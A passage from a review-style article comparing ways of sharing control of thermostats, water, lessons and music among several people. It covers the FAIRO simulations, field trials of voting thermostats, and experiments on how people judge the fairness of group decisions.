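| Turn-taking | 49.6% | 46.2% | 59.6% | 51.8% |
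| Weighted turn-taking | 45.9% | 44.5% | 42.9% | 44.4% |
| Equal split | 21.4% | 20.5% | 49.5% | 30.5% |
| Proportional split | 26.7% | 24.9% | 24.4% | 25.3% |
| Single network, four inputs | 47.5% | 33.9% | 49.3% | 43.6% |
| Single network, three inputs | 34.2% | 31.5% | 63.6% | 43.1% |

Here FAIRO did raise the worst-off household's rate, to 53.5%, compared with at most 46.2% under any other rule. Compared with turn-taking, the first household gained 4.4 points and the second 7.8, while the third lost 6.1. The average also rose, because the first two households together gained more than the third lost. This is a far stronger result than the one for heating.

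The water tanks may be one reason for the difference. A household can store water it doesn't use, so a share that is slightly too large now can help satisfy it later. Heating has no equivalent, so a compromise temperature that satisfies nobody has no later benefit. Proportional division does badly because it meets the same fraction of every household's demand, so without stored water it satisfies either all three households or none.

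Zhao and colleagues also report that FAIRO increased the share of decisions in which supply covered more than 80% of demand by an average of 46.66%. This is the same measure as the average satisfaction rate, so it isn't separate evidence, and the two sets of figures agree to within half a percentage point. Nearly half of the 46.66% average comes from the comparison with the proportional split, where the increase is 110.6%. The increase over ordinary turn-taking is 3.5%.

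Zhao and colleagues did not compare FAIRO with max-min division, which would have been a harder test. Max-min gives small demands priority, needs no training, and tends to satisfy many households when satisfaction means reaching a threshold. If three households with empty tanks want 10, 20 and 30 gallons and the supply is 45, FAIRO with equal weights would give each of them 15 gallons and satisfy only the first. Max-min would give them 10, 17.5 and 17.5, enough to reach the threshold for the first two. It might still neglect the third household over time, and a record of past results could help prevent that.

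### Lessons

The classroom model starts from measurements of 15 people aged 20 to 30. In *adaPARL* (Taherisadr, Stavroulakis and Elmalaki, 2023), they watched Khan Academy lectures on biology, chemistry and physics, on a flat screen or in virtual reality, and then answered questions about them. An EEG headset recorded their brain activity, and software used the recordings to estimate their alertness and readiness to learn every ten minutes. *ERUDITE* (2023), which appears to describe the same group, lists eight men and seven women, with an average age of 26. It also reports that each lecture had five ten-minute parts, and that between parts the system could change the format or give the participant a break.

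Zhao and colleagues divided these 15 people into three profiles. The most tolerant could use a headset for more than 20 minutes without feeling sick, the next group had some sickness, and the last tolerated headsets least. The simulated class has one pupil with each profile. Each pupil starts every day in either the worst of eight learning states or a slightly better one. Whether a pupil counts as satisfied depends on a score that adds the improvement in their state to the value of the state, so a pupil who is already doing well can count as satisfied after an action that doesn't improve their state.

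FAIRO picks the desired action with the largest weighted effect on the other pupils, a rule under which extra weight can backfire when the effects are negative. The results were:

| Rule | Pupil 1 | Pupil 2 | Pupil 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAIRO | 63.9% | 64.7% | 63.8% | 64.1% |
| Turn-taking | 59.4% | 67.1% | 58.3% | 61.6% |
| Median weighted effect | 76.1% | 82.1% | 55.4% | 71.2% |
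| Single network, four inputs | 70.8% | 81.1% | 63.8% | 71.9% |
| Single network, three inputs | 69.2% | 78.7% | 60.4% | 69.4% |

FAIRO satisfied the two worst-off pupils more often than turn-taking did, but satisfied the other pupil 2.4 points less often. The single network with four inputs satisfied the first pupil 6.9 points more often than FAIRO did, and the second 16.4 points more often. It served the third pupil, presumably the one who tolerates headsets least, exactly as well as FAIRO did.

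Some results favour FAIRO. The third pupil's average satisfaction was the same under FAIRO and the four-input network, but it was much steadier under FAIRO, with a standard deviation of 0.018 compared with 0.115. Zhao and colleagues also report overlap, which seems to be the share of decisions that satisfied all three pupils together. It was 48.8% for FAIRO, 47.3% for the network and 50.7% for turn-taking. A teacher who worries about long bad spells might reasonably choose FAIRO, but the difference in overlap is too small to be strong evidence for it.

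The conference version leaves out the four-input network, so its readers can't make this comparison. The remaining three-input network gave the third pupil 3.4 points less than FAIRO did, so in that version FAIRO's equality seems to help that pupil.

The lessons table also contains an arithmetic error. It gives FAIRO's average divergence as 0.094 bits, and the text of the preprint gives 0.021, but the divergences for the three pairs of pupils are 0.022, 0.000 and 0.021, which average 0.014. The conference version uses the 0.094 figure and so understates FAIRO's reduction in divergence, reporting 83.5% when the correct average would give about 97.5%.

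### Ruling out needless losses first

*Fairness-informed Pareto Optimization* (Tanji, Vaiter and Laguel, 2026) examines programs that, like FAIRO, maximise a mixture of performance and fairness. The researchers trained a simple classifier on three samples of US employment data and added a penalty for unfairness. In all three, the penalty moved the results away from the Pareto front (the set of outcomes in which no group can do better unless another does worse) and so caused avoidable losses.

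Their remedy is to consider only outcomes on the front and choose the fairest. An inner calculation minimises a weighted sum of the groups' errors, which keeps the result on the front, and an outer one adjusts the weights to get the best value of the chosen fairness measure. The designer can still use any fairness measure, but this can no longer lead to an outcome that is worse for everyone.

The same two steps work on FAIRO's published averages. In the house, turn-taking beats every other rule in every room, so it is the only one left. For water, FAIRO, turn-taking and the three-input network remain, and FAIRO is the most equal. For lessons, the four-input network and the median-effect rule remain, and the network is more equal.

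Mittelstadt and colleagues propose instead setting a minimum rate for every group. Suppose a designer requires at least 60% satisfaction for each person in the house and the classroom, and 50% for each household's water, then picks the method with the highest average among those that meet the minimums. The result is again turn-taking for the house, the four-input network for the classroom and FAIRO for water. Different minimums or more weight on steadiness could change this. Still, two quite different ways of avoiding needless losses both lead to FAIRO only for water.

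### What the 35.36% measures

Zhao and colleagues say in both abstracts that FAIRO improves fairness by 35.36% on average. This figure is based on a measure they call equal opportunity, not on satisfaction rates. They adapted the term from machine learning, where it means that a classifier recognises positive cases equally well in every group. In their version, they count how many times each person has the highest similarity at a step.

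In the house, the three rooms had the highest similarity at 34%, 29.4% and 36.6% of steps, respectively. These shares differ from one another by 4.8 percentage points on average, which Zhao and colleagues report is 57.0%, 54.8%, 25.8% and 35.8% lower than under the other four rules. The average reduction is 43.35% for the house, 26.38% for water and 36.35% for lessons, or 35.36% across the three.

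The reductions are almost certainly percentage points, although the abstracts present them as percentages. In the lessons, FAIRO's average difference was 12.1 points, and the reported reduction from the median-effect rule was 54.6. These add up to 66.7, the largest possible difference, which occurs when the same pupil has the highest similarity at every step. A companion measure, which counts who has the lowest similarity, gives 66.6 for the median-effect rule. As percentages, the improvements would average about 84%, so the headline figure understates them.

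But the measure is a poor guide to fairness. With three people, the person in the middle has the highest similarity, so the measure shows how evenly they share the middle position. If three residents were satisfied 64.1%, 64.2% and 64.3% of the time every week, the second would always be in the middle, and the rule would get the worst possible score. If they instead took weekly turns at 90%, 60% and 30%, the score would be perfect.

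The conference version drops the four-input network from the heating comparison, which raises the heating figure to 49.2%. The abstract still gives 35.36%, although the three figures in the text now average 37.3%. Zhao and colleagues also report a 75% improvement over *FaiR-IoT*, but this measures inequality of weights, not of satisfaction.

### From simulation to a real household

FAIRO needed about 10,000 steps to settle in each application. In the house that is six weeks, and the satisfaction rates were measured after 50 days. A holiday, a new job or a change of season can easily alter a family's routine in that time. In a classroom, if the controller acted every ten minutes for five hours a day, 10,000 steps would take 333 school days, nearly two years in most countries. Training in a simulator beforehand would avoid the wait, but only if the simulated pupils resembled the real ones.

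The simulations also assume that the controller has correct information about what people want. In the house it looks up a temperature for each activity, and in the water network it receives the exact demand. If this information were wrong, the satisfaction records would be wrong too. Suppose the controller has 67°F stored for a resident at a desk who really wants 70°F. It would record every hour at 67°F as satisfying, even though the room is 3 degrees too cold for them. The three residents' records might then be equal, giving the controller no reason to change anything. Zhao and colleagues say that estimating preferences was not their aim, which is reasonable for a first test, but they did not check how much error FAIRO can tolerate.

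The 15 participants in the lessons were adults, and each profile is based on an average of five people. Taherisadr and colleagues fitted the lessons to individuals, so the data cover how people respond to a headset or a break, but not how they respond when the system gives them a break because a classmate is tired. Teenagers might well respond differently, particularly if they suspected that the same classmate always got their way.

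Each application also had only one set of three simulated users, and the house and the water network shared the same schedules. The water result, the best of the three, therefore depends on one pattern of demand and one formula for the supply. The water simulation could easily be repeated with other households, with max-min division added to the comparison, and with errors in the estimated demand, since it needs no human participants or physical network.

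## Field trials in offices, campuses and a gym

The simulated residents' wishes came from a lookup table, but real occupants have to tell the controller what they want. In most field trials, they vote on how they feel. *Thermovote* (Erickson and Cerpa, 2012) tested a voting system at the University of California, Merced, with all 39 people who worked in an administrative office and a graduate laboratory, which together had seven heating zones.

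### Votes averaged every ten minutes

Occupants voted from −3 (cold) to +3 (hot) on a phone or a website. Every ten minutes the controller averaged the votes in each zone, counting only each person's latest one. Anyone who had voted earlier in the day but not in those ten minutes counted as neutral, because people are quick to complain but rarely report being comfortable. The controller then solved the PMV formula for the temperature change that would bring the average vote to neutral.

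If five people have voted during the day and one of them now votes −3 while the others do nothing, the average is −0.6 and the room gets slightly warmer. The adjustments stop when the votes cancel out, as when two people vote −1 and one votes +2. Because the outcome depends on the average strength of people's complaints, they have the usual incentive to exaggerate.

The office went through three phases:

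| Phase | How the controller chose the temperature | Satisfied or somewhat satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, one week | Fixed set-points of 72 or 74°F | 25% |
| Learned, one week | A daily schedule corrected with the first week's votes | 67% |
| Real-time, three weeks | Votes from the last ten minutes | 100% |

In the laboratory, nobody was satisfied at baseline, and 80% were after five months of real-time voting.

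The surveys were small. Their percentages are consistent with 12 respondents in the office's first two surveys, 13 in its third and 15 in the laboratory's last, so "100%" was probably 13 people. Conditions in the office were also very poor at the start. In the baseline week, no office worker felt neutral and 76% felt at least slightly cool, so almost any controller that responded to complaints would have helped.

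The three phases ran consecutively in a single winter, and no comparison group kept the fixed set-points. Milder weather or the pleasure of being asked could therefore explain some of the improvement. Erickson and Cerpa cite evidence that people are more satisfied when they think they have control.

After five months, 19% of the laboratory's respondents felt cold according to the results table, but 6% according to the text. The results also don't show whether the same people had been cold from the start or different people were cold on different days.

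In one office zone, most votes during the baseline week were "cold", but many were "hot". Erickson and Cerpa suspect that a minority was trying to cancel out the majority. They considered a three-point scale, which would leave less room for exaggeration, but the controller would not have been able to distinguish slight discomfort from severe.

Real-time voting also used 10.1% less energy than the baseline strategy, whose energy use was estimated from past days with similar weather. The office became 2.1°F warmer on average and the laboratory 3.3°F cooler. Neighbouring rooms were therefore at more similar temperatures, so less heat leaked between them. A building without an overheated laboratory might not save any energy this way.

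To protect privacy, Erickson and Cerpa stored the votes without identifiers. The controller could identify people as they voted, but it kept no record of who had lost before. It therefore couldn't have used any of the rules that favour people with past losses, and nobody could check afterwards whether one person was uncomfortable every week. Storing a random code for each voter would have made both possible, but would have protected privacy somewhat less.

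### What people say they want

Erickson and Cerpa used a scale of sensations because people were poor judges of temperature. They asked occupants to name a comfortable temperature, then compared the answers with the temperatures at which those occupants were actually comfortable. The root mean square error, a kind of average that gives large errors extra weight, was 3.8°F.

That is more than the 2.5°F tolerance in Zhao and colleagues' simulations. If the errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, the exact temperature someone asks for will be outside their tolerance about half the time. Satisfaction records like FAIRO's would then often be wrong.

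PMV cannot replace asking occupants how they feel. During the baseline week in one office zone, PMV stayed close to zero, which should mean comfort, while the occupants voted cool or cold. PMV has also performed poorly in large comfort databases. Its accuracy in the Chinese records never exceeded 60%, even within a single climate zone, building type or type of heating or cooling, according to *Evaluation of the accuracy of PMV and its several revised models*.

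### Who votes

Voting systems respond to the people who vote, and they may not be typical. Azbil, a Japanese building-controls company, and Keio University compared voters with non-voters on an office floor of 298 workers. In the summer of 2019, the floor's temperature set-points were fixed for nine days, and then for eight days workers could vote "hot", "good" or "cold" on their computers.

Each "cold" vote raised the zone's set-point by 0.5°C, and each "hot" vote lowered it by the same amount. A "hot" vote also lowered the set-point by 2.5°C for the first ten minutes so that the voter would feel a difference. The votes amount to a running tally in which opposite votes cancel out. Azbil describes no limit on how often one person can vote. Without a limit, someone who votes repeatedly could outweigh several colleagues who vote less often.

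The results come from 87 people who answered surveys both before and after the change. The share who were satisfied or neutral rose by 9.3 percentage points, and self-rated work efficiency rose by 2.5 points out of 100. Satisfaction rose more among non-voters (14.0 points) than among voters (4.5 points). Azbil attributes this to some uncomfortable people who hadn't bothered to vote but benefited when others did. Some non-voters also said they had held back out of consideration for their colleagues, so a system that counts only votes would not account for their preferences.

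Azbil also reports a 3% energy saving, based on two hot days before the change and six after it. The chillers used 6% less energy, but the fans used 8% more. With so few days and no comparison floor, it is uncertain whether the change reduced overall energy use or increased it.

Comfy, a commercial system, puts even more emphasis on quick relief. In *Control for the People*, Baker and Hoyt describe how it worked in 2016, when both were employees of its maker, Building Robotics. A click on "Warm my space" or "Cool my space" starts a ten-minute stream of warm or cool air. If someone else in the zone makes the opposite request, the stream stops. Over time, the software learns a daily schedule of set-points from all the clicks.

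Unlike turn-taking with a set-point, the stream of air lets people feel their turn even if the room as a whole barely changes.

Baker and Hoyt call conflicting requests uncommon, perhaps partly because people often want warmth and cooling at different times. In their data from 16 sites in the United States and India, requests for warmth peak at about 10 am and requests for cooling at about 1:30 pm. Temperature preferences still overlap, since about one user in ten asks for cooling at an average room temperature below 69°F, while the average request for warmth comes at 71.3°F. A fifth of users make a request every week. Baker and Hoyt did not survey satisfaction, so it is unclear whether people who rarely made requests were comfortable or had given up.

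### A campus where staff decide

The University of California, Davis, collects votes on a much larger scale but leaves the decisions to its staff. *Upscaling participatory thermal sensing* (Sanguinetti, Pritoni and colleagues, 2017) reports that the university's TherMOOstat app received 12,000 votes in 23 months. Earlier field trials were far smaller, and the longest the paper lists had 61 participants over 40 weeks.

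The 12,000 votes came from more than 100 buildings, or about five votes per building per month. That is too few for automatic control, because when nobody votes, software can't determine whether people are comfortable, the room is empty or nobody uses the app. Thermovote treats silent people as neutral, which would be much riskier here.

Users cast about 900 votes a month at first, then fewer. In a sample from the first half of 2016, 77% of users had voted only once or twice. The design of the app affected who took part. Staff made up only 4% of those who voted through the university's web portal, but 42% of those who used a later version for phones. In a survey of about 50 users, 98% said they voted when they were uncomfortable, and 11 to 13% when they were comfortable or when someone encouraged them. Those who expected a quick response had voted less often, and some were frustrated that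 nothing had changed.

Three employees, whose combined time equals one full-time job, compare the votes with data from the buildings' control systems. This has an advantage over any formula because some apparent disagreements are caused by faults. When people in one room complained of heat and people next door complained of cold, staff found that a closed vent in the warm room was pushing extra air into the rooms around it. Opening the vent solved the problem for both groups, whereas averaging their votes would have left both uncomfortable.

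When people in the same zone really disagree, staff explain to each of them where the zone's boundaries lie and how others there feel, and suggest ways to adapt. The explanations tell people why they can't have what they want, but some people's preferences still go unmet. Sanguinetti and colleagues don't report whether the explanations made those people more satisfied, and they had no measurements of the energy the programme saved.

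### Profiles in place of constant voting

Because people tire of voting, *An Occupant-participatory Approach for Thermal Comfort Enhancement and Energy Conservation in Buildings* (Lam, Yuan and Wang) uses votes mainly to build a profile of each person. Its system, OPTC, estimates a person's heat output from their age, sex, height and weight, and estimates how quickly that output falls after they come in and sit down. It combines these estimates with the indoor and outdoor temperatures to predict the person's vote on the scale from −3 to +3. A vote between −1 and +1 counts as comfortable.

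The controller chooses a set-point in three steps:

1. Find the temperature with the smallest total predicted discomfort.
2. Check whether a target share of people, such as 80%, would be comfortable.
3. If not, drop the person whose preferred temperature is furthest away and start again with the rest.

As printed, the rule counts only the people it hasn't dropped when checking whether the target share is comfortable. Suppose ten people share a room, and the best temperature suits seven of them. That 70% misses the target, so the controller drops one of the other three. Seven of nine is 78%, still too low, so it drops another. Seven of the remaining eight are comfortable, and the rule stops with a score of 88%, although only 70% of the people in the room are comfortable. If everyone's preferences stay the same, the controller will drop the same two people at every decision.

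Participants in the trials worried less about privacy than about the controller leaving them out, and all of them registered.

One trial took place in a lecture theatre with 87 students when it was 31.4°C outside. No more than about 40% were comfortable at any time during the first hour, at the usual set-point of 21.5°C, compared with about 90% during the second hour, under OPTC. But the students had walked in from the heat just before the first hour, and by the second they had been in a cool room for some time. Reversing the order with another class would have shown how much of the improvement came from the controller.

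The other trial compared two working weeks in an office room with 13 people. About 55% of votes were in the comfortable range under a fixed 22°C and 89% under OPTC. Lam and colleagues also break the votes down by person, which makes this better evidence about minorities than the other trials. Under OPTC, 12 of the 13 people had a median vote of neutral, compared with one under the fixed 22°C. So in this room, the rule didn't help most people by making a large minority uncomfortable. The estimated energy saving was 18%, assuming conditions were the same in both weeks.

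The room in this office took about 4.5 minutes on average to reach a new set-point. People in some air-conditioned offices might therefore notice six-minute turns if the changes are small, even if people in most houses would not.

### One dispute under five systems

The trials took place in different buildings and seasons, so their satisfaction rates can't show which rule is best. Applying the rules to the same dispute is more informative. For example, five people might share a zone where three vote "slightly cool" (−1), one votes "hot" (+3), and the fifth is comfortable and doesn't vote.

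| System | How it settles the dispute | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Thermovote | The votes add up to zero | No change |
| Tally in the Japanese office | Three "cold" votes against one "hot" vote | 1°C warmer |
| Comfy | The latest request stops the one before | No more warm air if the hot person clicks last |
| OPTC | Smallest total discomfort, then the 80% target | Warmer, until the three are neutral |
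| TherMOOstat | Staff investigate | A repair, or an explanation |

The table assumes that OPTC's profiles match the votes and that everyone reacts equally to a temperature change. One strong complaint stops any change under Thermovote but counts for no more than a mild one in the tally. Under Comfy, timing matters more than the number of people on each side. None of the five systems gives the hot person more influence next time to make up for losing today.

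### Choosing music for a gym

Preferences for music, like those for a lesson mode, can't be averaged. McCarthy and Anagnost (2002) describe MusicFX in a patent, *Member preference control of an environment*. They built the system for a company gym in Northbrook, Illinois, and presented it in 1998. The gym had over 600 members and could play 91 stations, each with its own genre. Staff had been using only the three that caused the fewest complaints. Even so, music accounted for half of all spoken complaints, and the people who complained tended to get their way.

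With MusicFX, members rated every genre once, from −2 (hate) to +2 (love), and swiped a badge when they came in. If r_ij is person j's rating of genre i, the genre's score is

G_i = Σ (r_ij + 2)², summed over everyone present

McCarthy and Anagnost squared the ratings to widen the gap between popular and unpopular genres. Each person therefore contributes 16 points to a genre they love, 9 to one they like, 4 to one they feel neutral about, 1 to one they dislike and 0 to one they hate.

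Squaring also favours genres that divide people. If five people are exercising, a genre that three love and two hate scores 48, while one that all five like scores 45. To prevent this, staff could set a filter that removed any genre somebody present hated. But the filter applied only after the system had narrowed the list to the top few genres, so if each of those had someone who hated it, nothing would be left to play.

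The system then picked at random among the top few genres, with each genre's chance proportional to its score. McCarthy and Anagnost added this randomness because most people exercised at the same time each day. If the top genre always won, the same group would hear the same music every day, and a genre that only a few members loved might never play. In their example with five people, the top genre has a 48% chance. One of the five is indifferent to it but loves or likes the other two candidates, and would never hear either if the top genre always won.

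Random selection gives minority tastes some airtime without keeping records, but a member who hears a genre they dislike three days running has no better odds on the fourth. The patent mentions a second algorithm, intended to spread satisfaction more equally. At least one later prototype for shared playlists gives better odds to people whose songs have come up less often.

Stored ratings meant that quiet members counted as much as vocal ones, which was one of the aims. But the ratings weren't always reliable. Members often changed them mid-workout, when they found they disliked or even hated a station they had rated more highly. As with the 3.8°F error, people know what they dislike when they experience it but can't always predict it. Changing a rating also didn't guarantee different music, because the station stayed on as long as it remained among the top few.

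A newer use of the same idea is choosing concert programmes. In *Recommending for the Audience*, Willemsen and Liang matched songs to listeners' musical profiles for one opera singer and one choir. A programme has many songs, so it can include something for different tastes in a way that a single choice can't.

### Personal heaters, fans and smaller zones

For temperature, letting people heat or cool themselves is often better than any of these rules. The need is considerable, since only 44% of 144 buildings surveyed in the United States, Canada, Europe and Australia met the usual goal of satisfying 80% of occupants (Kim, 2018, *Advancing comfort technology and analytics to personalize thermal experience*).

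In a winter trial in Berkeley, California, office workers had adjustable footwarmers while the building's heating set-point gradually fell from 70 to 66°F. Their comfort stayed statistically the same, and heating energy fell by 38 to 75%, depending on the set-point and the weather. Each footwarmer used an average of 11 to 21 watts over working hours and saved 500 to 700 watts of heating. Not everyone benefited, because some people found the footwarmers awkward to use.

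Ordinary space heaters can increase energy use. Erickson and Cerpa found four in their building, rated at 1,000 to 1,500 watts, and estimated that such heaters could raise weekly energy use by 7% in about a third of the zones. The Berkeley savings depended on efficient devices and on turning down the central heating. Handing out heaters without lowering the thermostat will probably raise a building's energy bill.

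A heated and cooled office chair, which uses less than 16 watts for heating and 3.6 for cooling, can keep 90% of its users comfortable over a 20°F range of room temperatures. The temperatures requested in the house with three residents span only 15°F. The chair can't help somebody who is asleep in bed, but a shared temperature matters much less when most people can warm or cool themselves.

Data from personal devices can also show the controller what people want. Kim gave internet-connected chairs to 37 workers in a county office building in California and collected 4,655 survey answers. Models trained on each person's data predicted their preferences better than PMV did, and chair use was a strong predictor. People have little reason to exaggerate their preferences when setting the chair, because anyone who turns the heat up too far will be too hot. They would have a reason if the building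 used the chairs' settings to choose the room temperature, since they could then run the heater to get a warmer room.

Guo and Zhang (2025) equipped 12 workstations in a laboratory office at Syracuse University with desk heating and cooling, floor heating and fans, and studied how people used them at different room temperatures. In results published in 2026, apparently from the same test, 78.5% of participants used the equipment in the first session and 88.3% in the second, but only 57% preferred having it. Participants wanted it to be smaller, simpler and quieter at high fan speeds.

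Another option is to divide a building into smaller zones, so that fewer people share each temperature. Jung and Jazizadeh, in *Energy Saving Potentials of Integrating Personal Thermal Comfort Models*, simulated a building under three rules: majority vote, minimizing the total gap between the set-point and people's preferences, and a rule that also accounts for each person's sensitivity to temperature changes. The number of people sharing a zone affected the results more than the choice of rule did. The maximum gain in energy efficiency, a measure that included comfort, was between 11 and 21% with fewer than six people per zone, and smaller in more crowded zones.

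Extra temperature zones need more equipment, and heat leaks between neighbouring rooms at different temperatures. A small office may therefore find a few footwarmers cheaper than new ducts and controls. Neither approach helps a class that has to follow one lesson together, but in a gym, headphones can give one person different music without changing it for everyone else, much as a footwarmer warms one person without heating the whole room.

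## Experiments and surveys on how people judge shared decisions

In the field trials, researchers mostly asked people whether they were comfortable, not whether they thought the decisions were fair. Experiments on fairness usually use something easier to control than a thermostat, such as a list of video clips, a choice of restaurant or a two-minute game.

### Choosing television for three people

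Masthoff, in *Group modeling*, gave 39 computing students the following ratings, from 1 (hate) to 10 (really like), and asked which clips the three viewers should watch together if they had time for one clip, for two, and so on up to seven:

| Clip | John | Adam | Mary |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| B | 4 | 9 | 5 |
| C | 3 | 8 | 2 |
| D | 6 | 9 | 7 |
| E | 10 | 7 | 9 |
| F | 9 | 9 | 8 |
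| G | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| H | 8 | 9 | 6 |
| I | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| J | 8 | 8 | 6 |

Seven students chose exactly as if they were ranking the clips by average rating. Five followed "least misery", also called max-min, which ranks each clip by its lowest rating. Another five matched a mix of the two, which averages the ratings but excludes any clip that someone strongly dislikes. Six more followed least misery until the last clip. Only two used some form of turn-taking.

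These counts are weaker evidence of which rule people prefer than they seem, because all three rules start with the same five clips (D, E, F, H and J), so a student's label depends largely on the sixth and seventh choices. The evidence that students wanted to spare Adam is clearer. Clip A would win a plurality vote, since John and Mary both give it 10, but almost everyone started with F, which all three viewers like.

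Some students also kept track of who had lost out. One added clip A at the end because "Mary seems to lose out in most clips". Another included A and then chose D to make it up to Adam. Controllers that record past losses do this more systematically.

Eight students levelled down, ranking G ahead of D even though D is at least as good for everyone and better for Adam and Mary. Two explained that they were looking at how far apart the ratings were. Masthoff concludes that fairness mattered more to these students than pleasure, though some of the other six may have misread the table.

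In a second experiment, 22 university staff imagined that they were John, watching with two friends. Each judged three sequences of clips, rating how satisfied each viewer would be on a scale from 1 to 7. Four of the sequences shared the same five clips and differed mainly in the sixth:

| Rule | Sixth clip | Its ratings (John, Adam, Mary) | Total ratings for all six clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | A | 10, 1, 10 | 51, 43, 46 |
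| Average without misery | B | 4, 9, 5 | 45, 51, 41 |
| Least misery | G | 6, 6, 5 | 47, 48, 41 |
| Product of the ratings | I | 10, 3, 7 | 51, 45, 43 |

The least-misery sequence has slightly more equal totals than the others, as measured by the coefficient of variation. It was also the only one of the four that left somebody dissatisfied on average. The staff thought Mary would be less satisfied with it than with the sequence containing B, although she rates B and G the same. Masthoff suggests this is because B at least pleases Adam, while G pleases nobody, which makes missing a favourite feel worse.

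Almost all the staff mentioned whether people had got to see their favourites. This is a point in favour of turn-taking, which gives everyone exactly what they want some of the time. A satisfaction record based on a tolerance would not show whether people got their favourites, because it counts a bearable compromise and a favourite as equally good.

The product rule, which is related to proportional fairness but applied clip by clip, did best. It was the only rule whose sequence every judge rated at least 4 out of 7 for every viewer. But only seven or eight people judged each sequence, and all the sequences came from a single table of ratings.

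### Restaurants for five friends

In *Consensus vs. Dissent*, Waterschoot, Tintarev and Barile (2026) tested similar rules on 284 people recruited online. Each participant saw four fictional groups of five friends, with each friend's ratings of ten restaurants. The friends had already visited the rule's top three restaurants, and the participant judged its fourth choice.

Six of the seven conditions used a fixed rule. In the seventh, a language model trained on ratings from an earlier experiment with 288 people predicted how people would judge each rule's recommendation, and the system used the one with the best predicted scores. Participants then rated the recommendation from −3 to +3 on whether it was fair to everyone, whether the friends would be satisfied and whether they would agree on it:

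| Rule | Fairness | Satisfaction | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by the language model | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| Turn-taking | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Highest total rating | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| Least misery | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| Approval voting | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.47 |
| Majority | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Highest single rating | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.18 |

The order is plausible, but the differences are small compared with the variation in individual answers (the standard deviations for fairness were around 1.7). Overall, the choice of rule had no statistically significant effect on perceived fairness (p = 0.068). How the group was divided had a large effect, and so did the combination of rule and group. For instance, when the friends formed two camps, participants found the language model's choices fairer than those of approval voting or the highest total.

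In the earlier experiment, choosing the restaurant with the highest single rating worked well when the friends had similar tastes and badly when one person disagreed with the rest. One person's enthusiasm is a good guide to what the others want only if they all like the same things. A household may therefore need different rules for different disputes. The language model seems to have picked up some of this pattern, since it always chose either turn-taking or the highest total for groups with one dissenter.

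All these judgements came from outsiders who did not have to eat at the chosen restaurant. People who call a choice fair to a fictional dissenter might feel differently if they were the dissenter every month.

### Do people understand the rule?

In *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?*, Waterschoot and Tintarev (2025) tested whether explaining a rule for combining preferences helps people understand it. They randomly assigned 271 people to one of three rules (highest total, least misery or approval voting) and to no explanation, a written one, or a written one with a chart. Every group in the experiment had one dissenter.

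After six practice examples, participants answered 72% of the test questions correctly on average. Neither kind of explanation made a significant difference, but the decision rule did. Participants understood least misery better than approval voting, and felt they understood the highest-total rule better than approval voting. Those without an explanation could still see the ratings and earlier decisions, which may have been enough for them to understand the rule. A thermostat app that showed everyone's requests next to the resulting set-point might therefore help as much as a paragraph about the algorithm.

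On the hardest questions, participants had to identify which change would produce a different recommendation, and they got only 52 to 54% right. Anyone who wants to manipulate a rule has to solve the same kind of problem, so this result matters for honesty as well as understanding.

### Exaggerating under the mean

Manipulating a mean requires much less insight, because anyone who finds the result too low can ask for more. Theory shows that exaggerating helps under the mean but not under the median. However, Marchese and Montefiori (2011) point out in *Strategy versus sincerity in mean voting* that models of mean voting differ in how much exaggeration they predict.

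In a laboratory experiment, participants with different preferred numbers voted on a scale from 0 to 20, and the outcome was the average of their votes. The votes polarised. People were more likely to vote strategically once they had some experience and knew the previous result. Members of a household have a lot of experience making decisions together and know how earlier ones turned out.

Exaggeration may be hard to detect from the outcome alone. Suppose five people prefer 2, 6, 10, 14 and 18. The mean is 10 if they all vote honestly, and it is still 10 if the two lowest vote 0 and the two highest vote 20. But if only the two lowest have learned to exaggerate, the mean falls to 8.4. Uneven experience can therefore do more harm than exaggeration by everyone, and the resident who installed the thermostat may learn to exaggerate before the others do.

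Some people may exaggerate under any rule, so polarised votes under the mean are not conclusive evidence that the rule causes them. A good test would give the same people the same preferences under both the mean and the median. Any exaggeration that remained under the median would be due to habit or confusion.

### When unfairness comes early or late

People's sense of fairness can also change while a system is running. In *Dynamic Fairness Perceptions in Human-Robot Interaction*, Claure, Candon and colleagues (2024) had 40 people play the arcade game Space Invaders against a robot. A second robot, Nao, could help either player by shooting enemies on that player's side of the screen. Participants earned an extra dollar for each game they won.

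In the first two-minute game, Nao switched sides after every ten enemies. In each of the other two it spent one minute helping only one player and the other minute helping both equally. Half the participants were the favoured player in these games, and for the other half it was their opponent. Participants then watched a recording of each game and rated, from 1 to 5, how fair Nao's support for them had been:

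| When Nao helped only one player | Start | Middle | End | Game as a whole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First minute | 2.88 | 1.92 | 2.22 | 1.60 |
| Second minute | 2.82 | 3.28 | 1.82 | 1.63 |

The games with early and late unfairness got almost the same overall rating, far below the 3.48 for the game with equal help. Claure and colleagues had expected late unfairness to do more damage because people would remember it better. A minute of equal treatment after the one-sided minute produced no significant recovery.

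In both games, the overall rating was also lower than the rating at any of the three moments. People don't seem to have averaged their impressions the way a satisfaction record does, and may have judged the whole game by its worst part. Controllers such as FAIRO give old losses less weight over time. These results give some reason to doubt that people forget losses at the same rate, but a two-minute game can't show what residents remember after a week.

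Across all three games, favoured participants gave an average overall rating of 2.45 and the others 1.96, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). Even those who gained didn't think the help was particularly fair, but they did feel closer to Nao and had more confidence in its performance. Asking residents whether they like or trust a controller could therefore give a different answer from asking whether it is fair.

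The game with equal help always came first, which weakens the experiment's main comparison because some of the later drop might reflect boredom or growing suspicion of the robot.

### A fairness formula that people did not recognise

Chang, Baraka and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Efficiency in Human-Agent Teams*, compared a designer's measure of fairness with people's opinions. A simulated robot assigned cookie-decorating tasks to two workers. The tasks were dragging whole letters onto a cookie, which was easy, and building letters from small squares, which was slow. The second worker was a program, but participants thought it was a person in the next room.

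One algorithm maximised output, while the other was designed to equalise how much of each person's work matched their abilities and preferences. Chang and colleagues simulated 500,000 teams and chose teammates from the 7,072 teams (1.4%) where the two algorithms' fairness scores under the formula differed most. If people's idea of fairness matched the formula, they should have noticed the difference.

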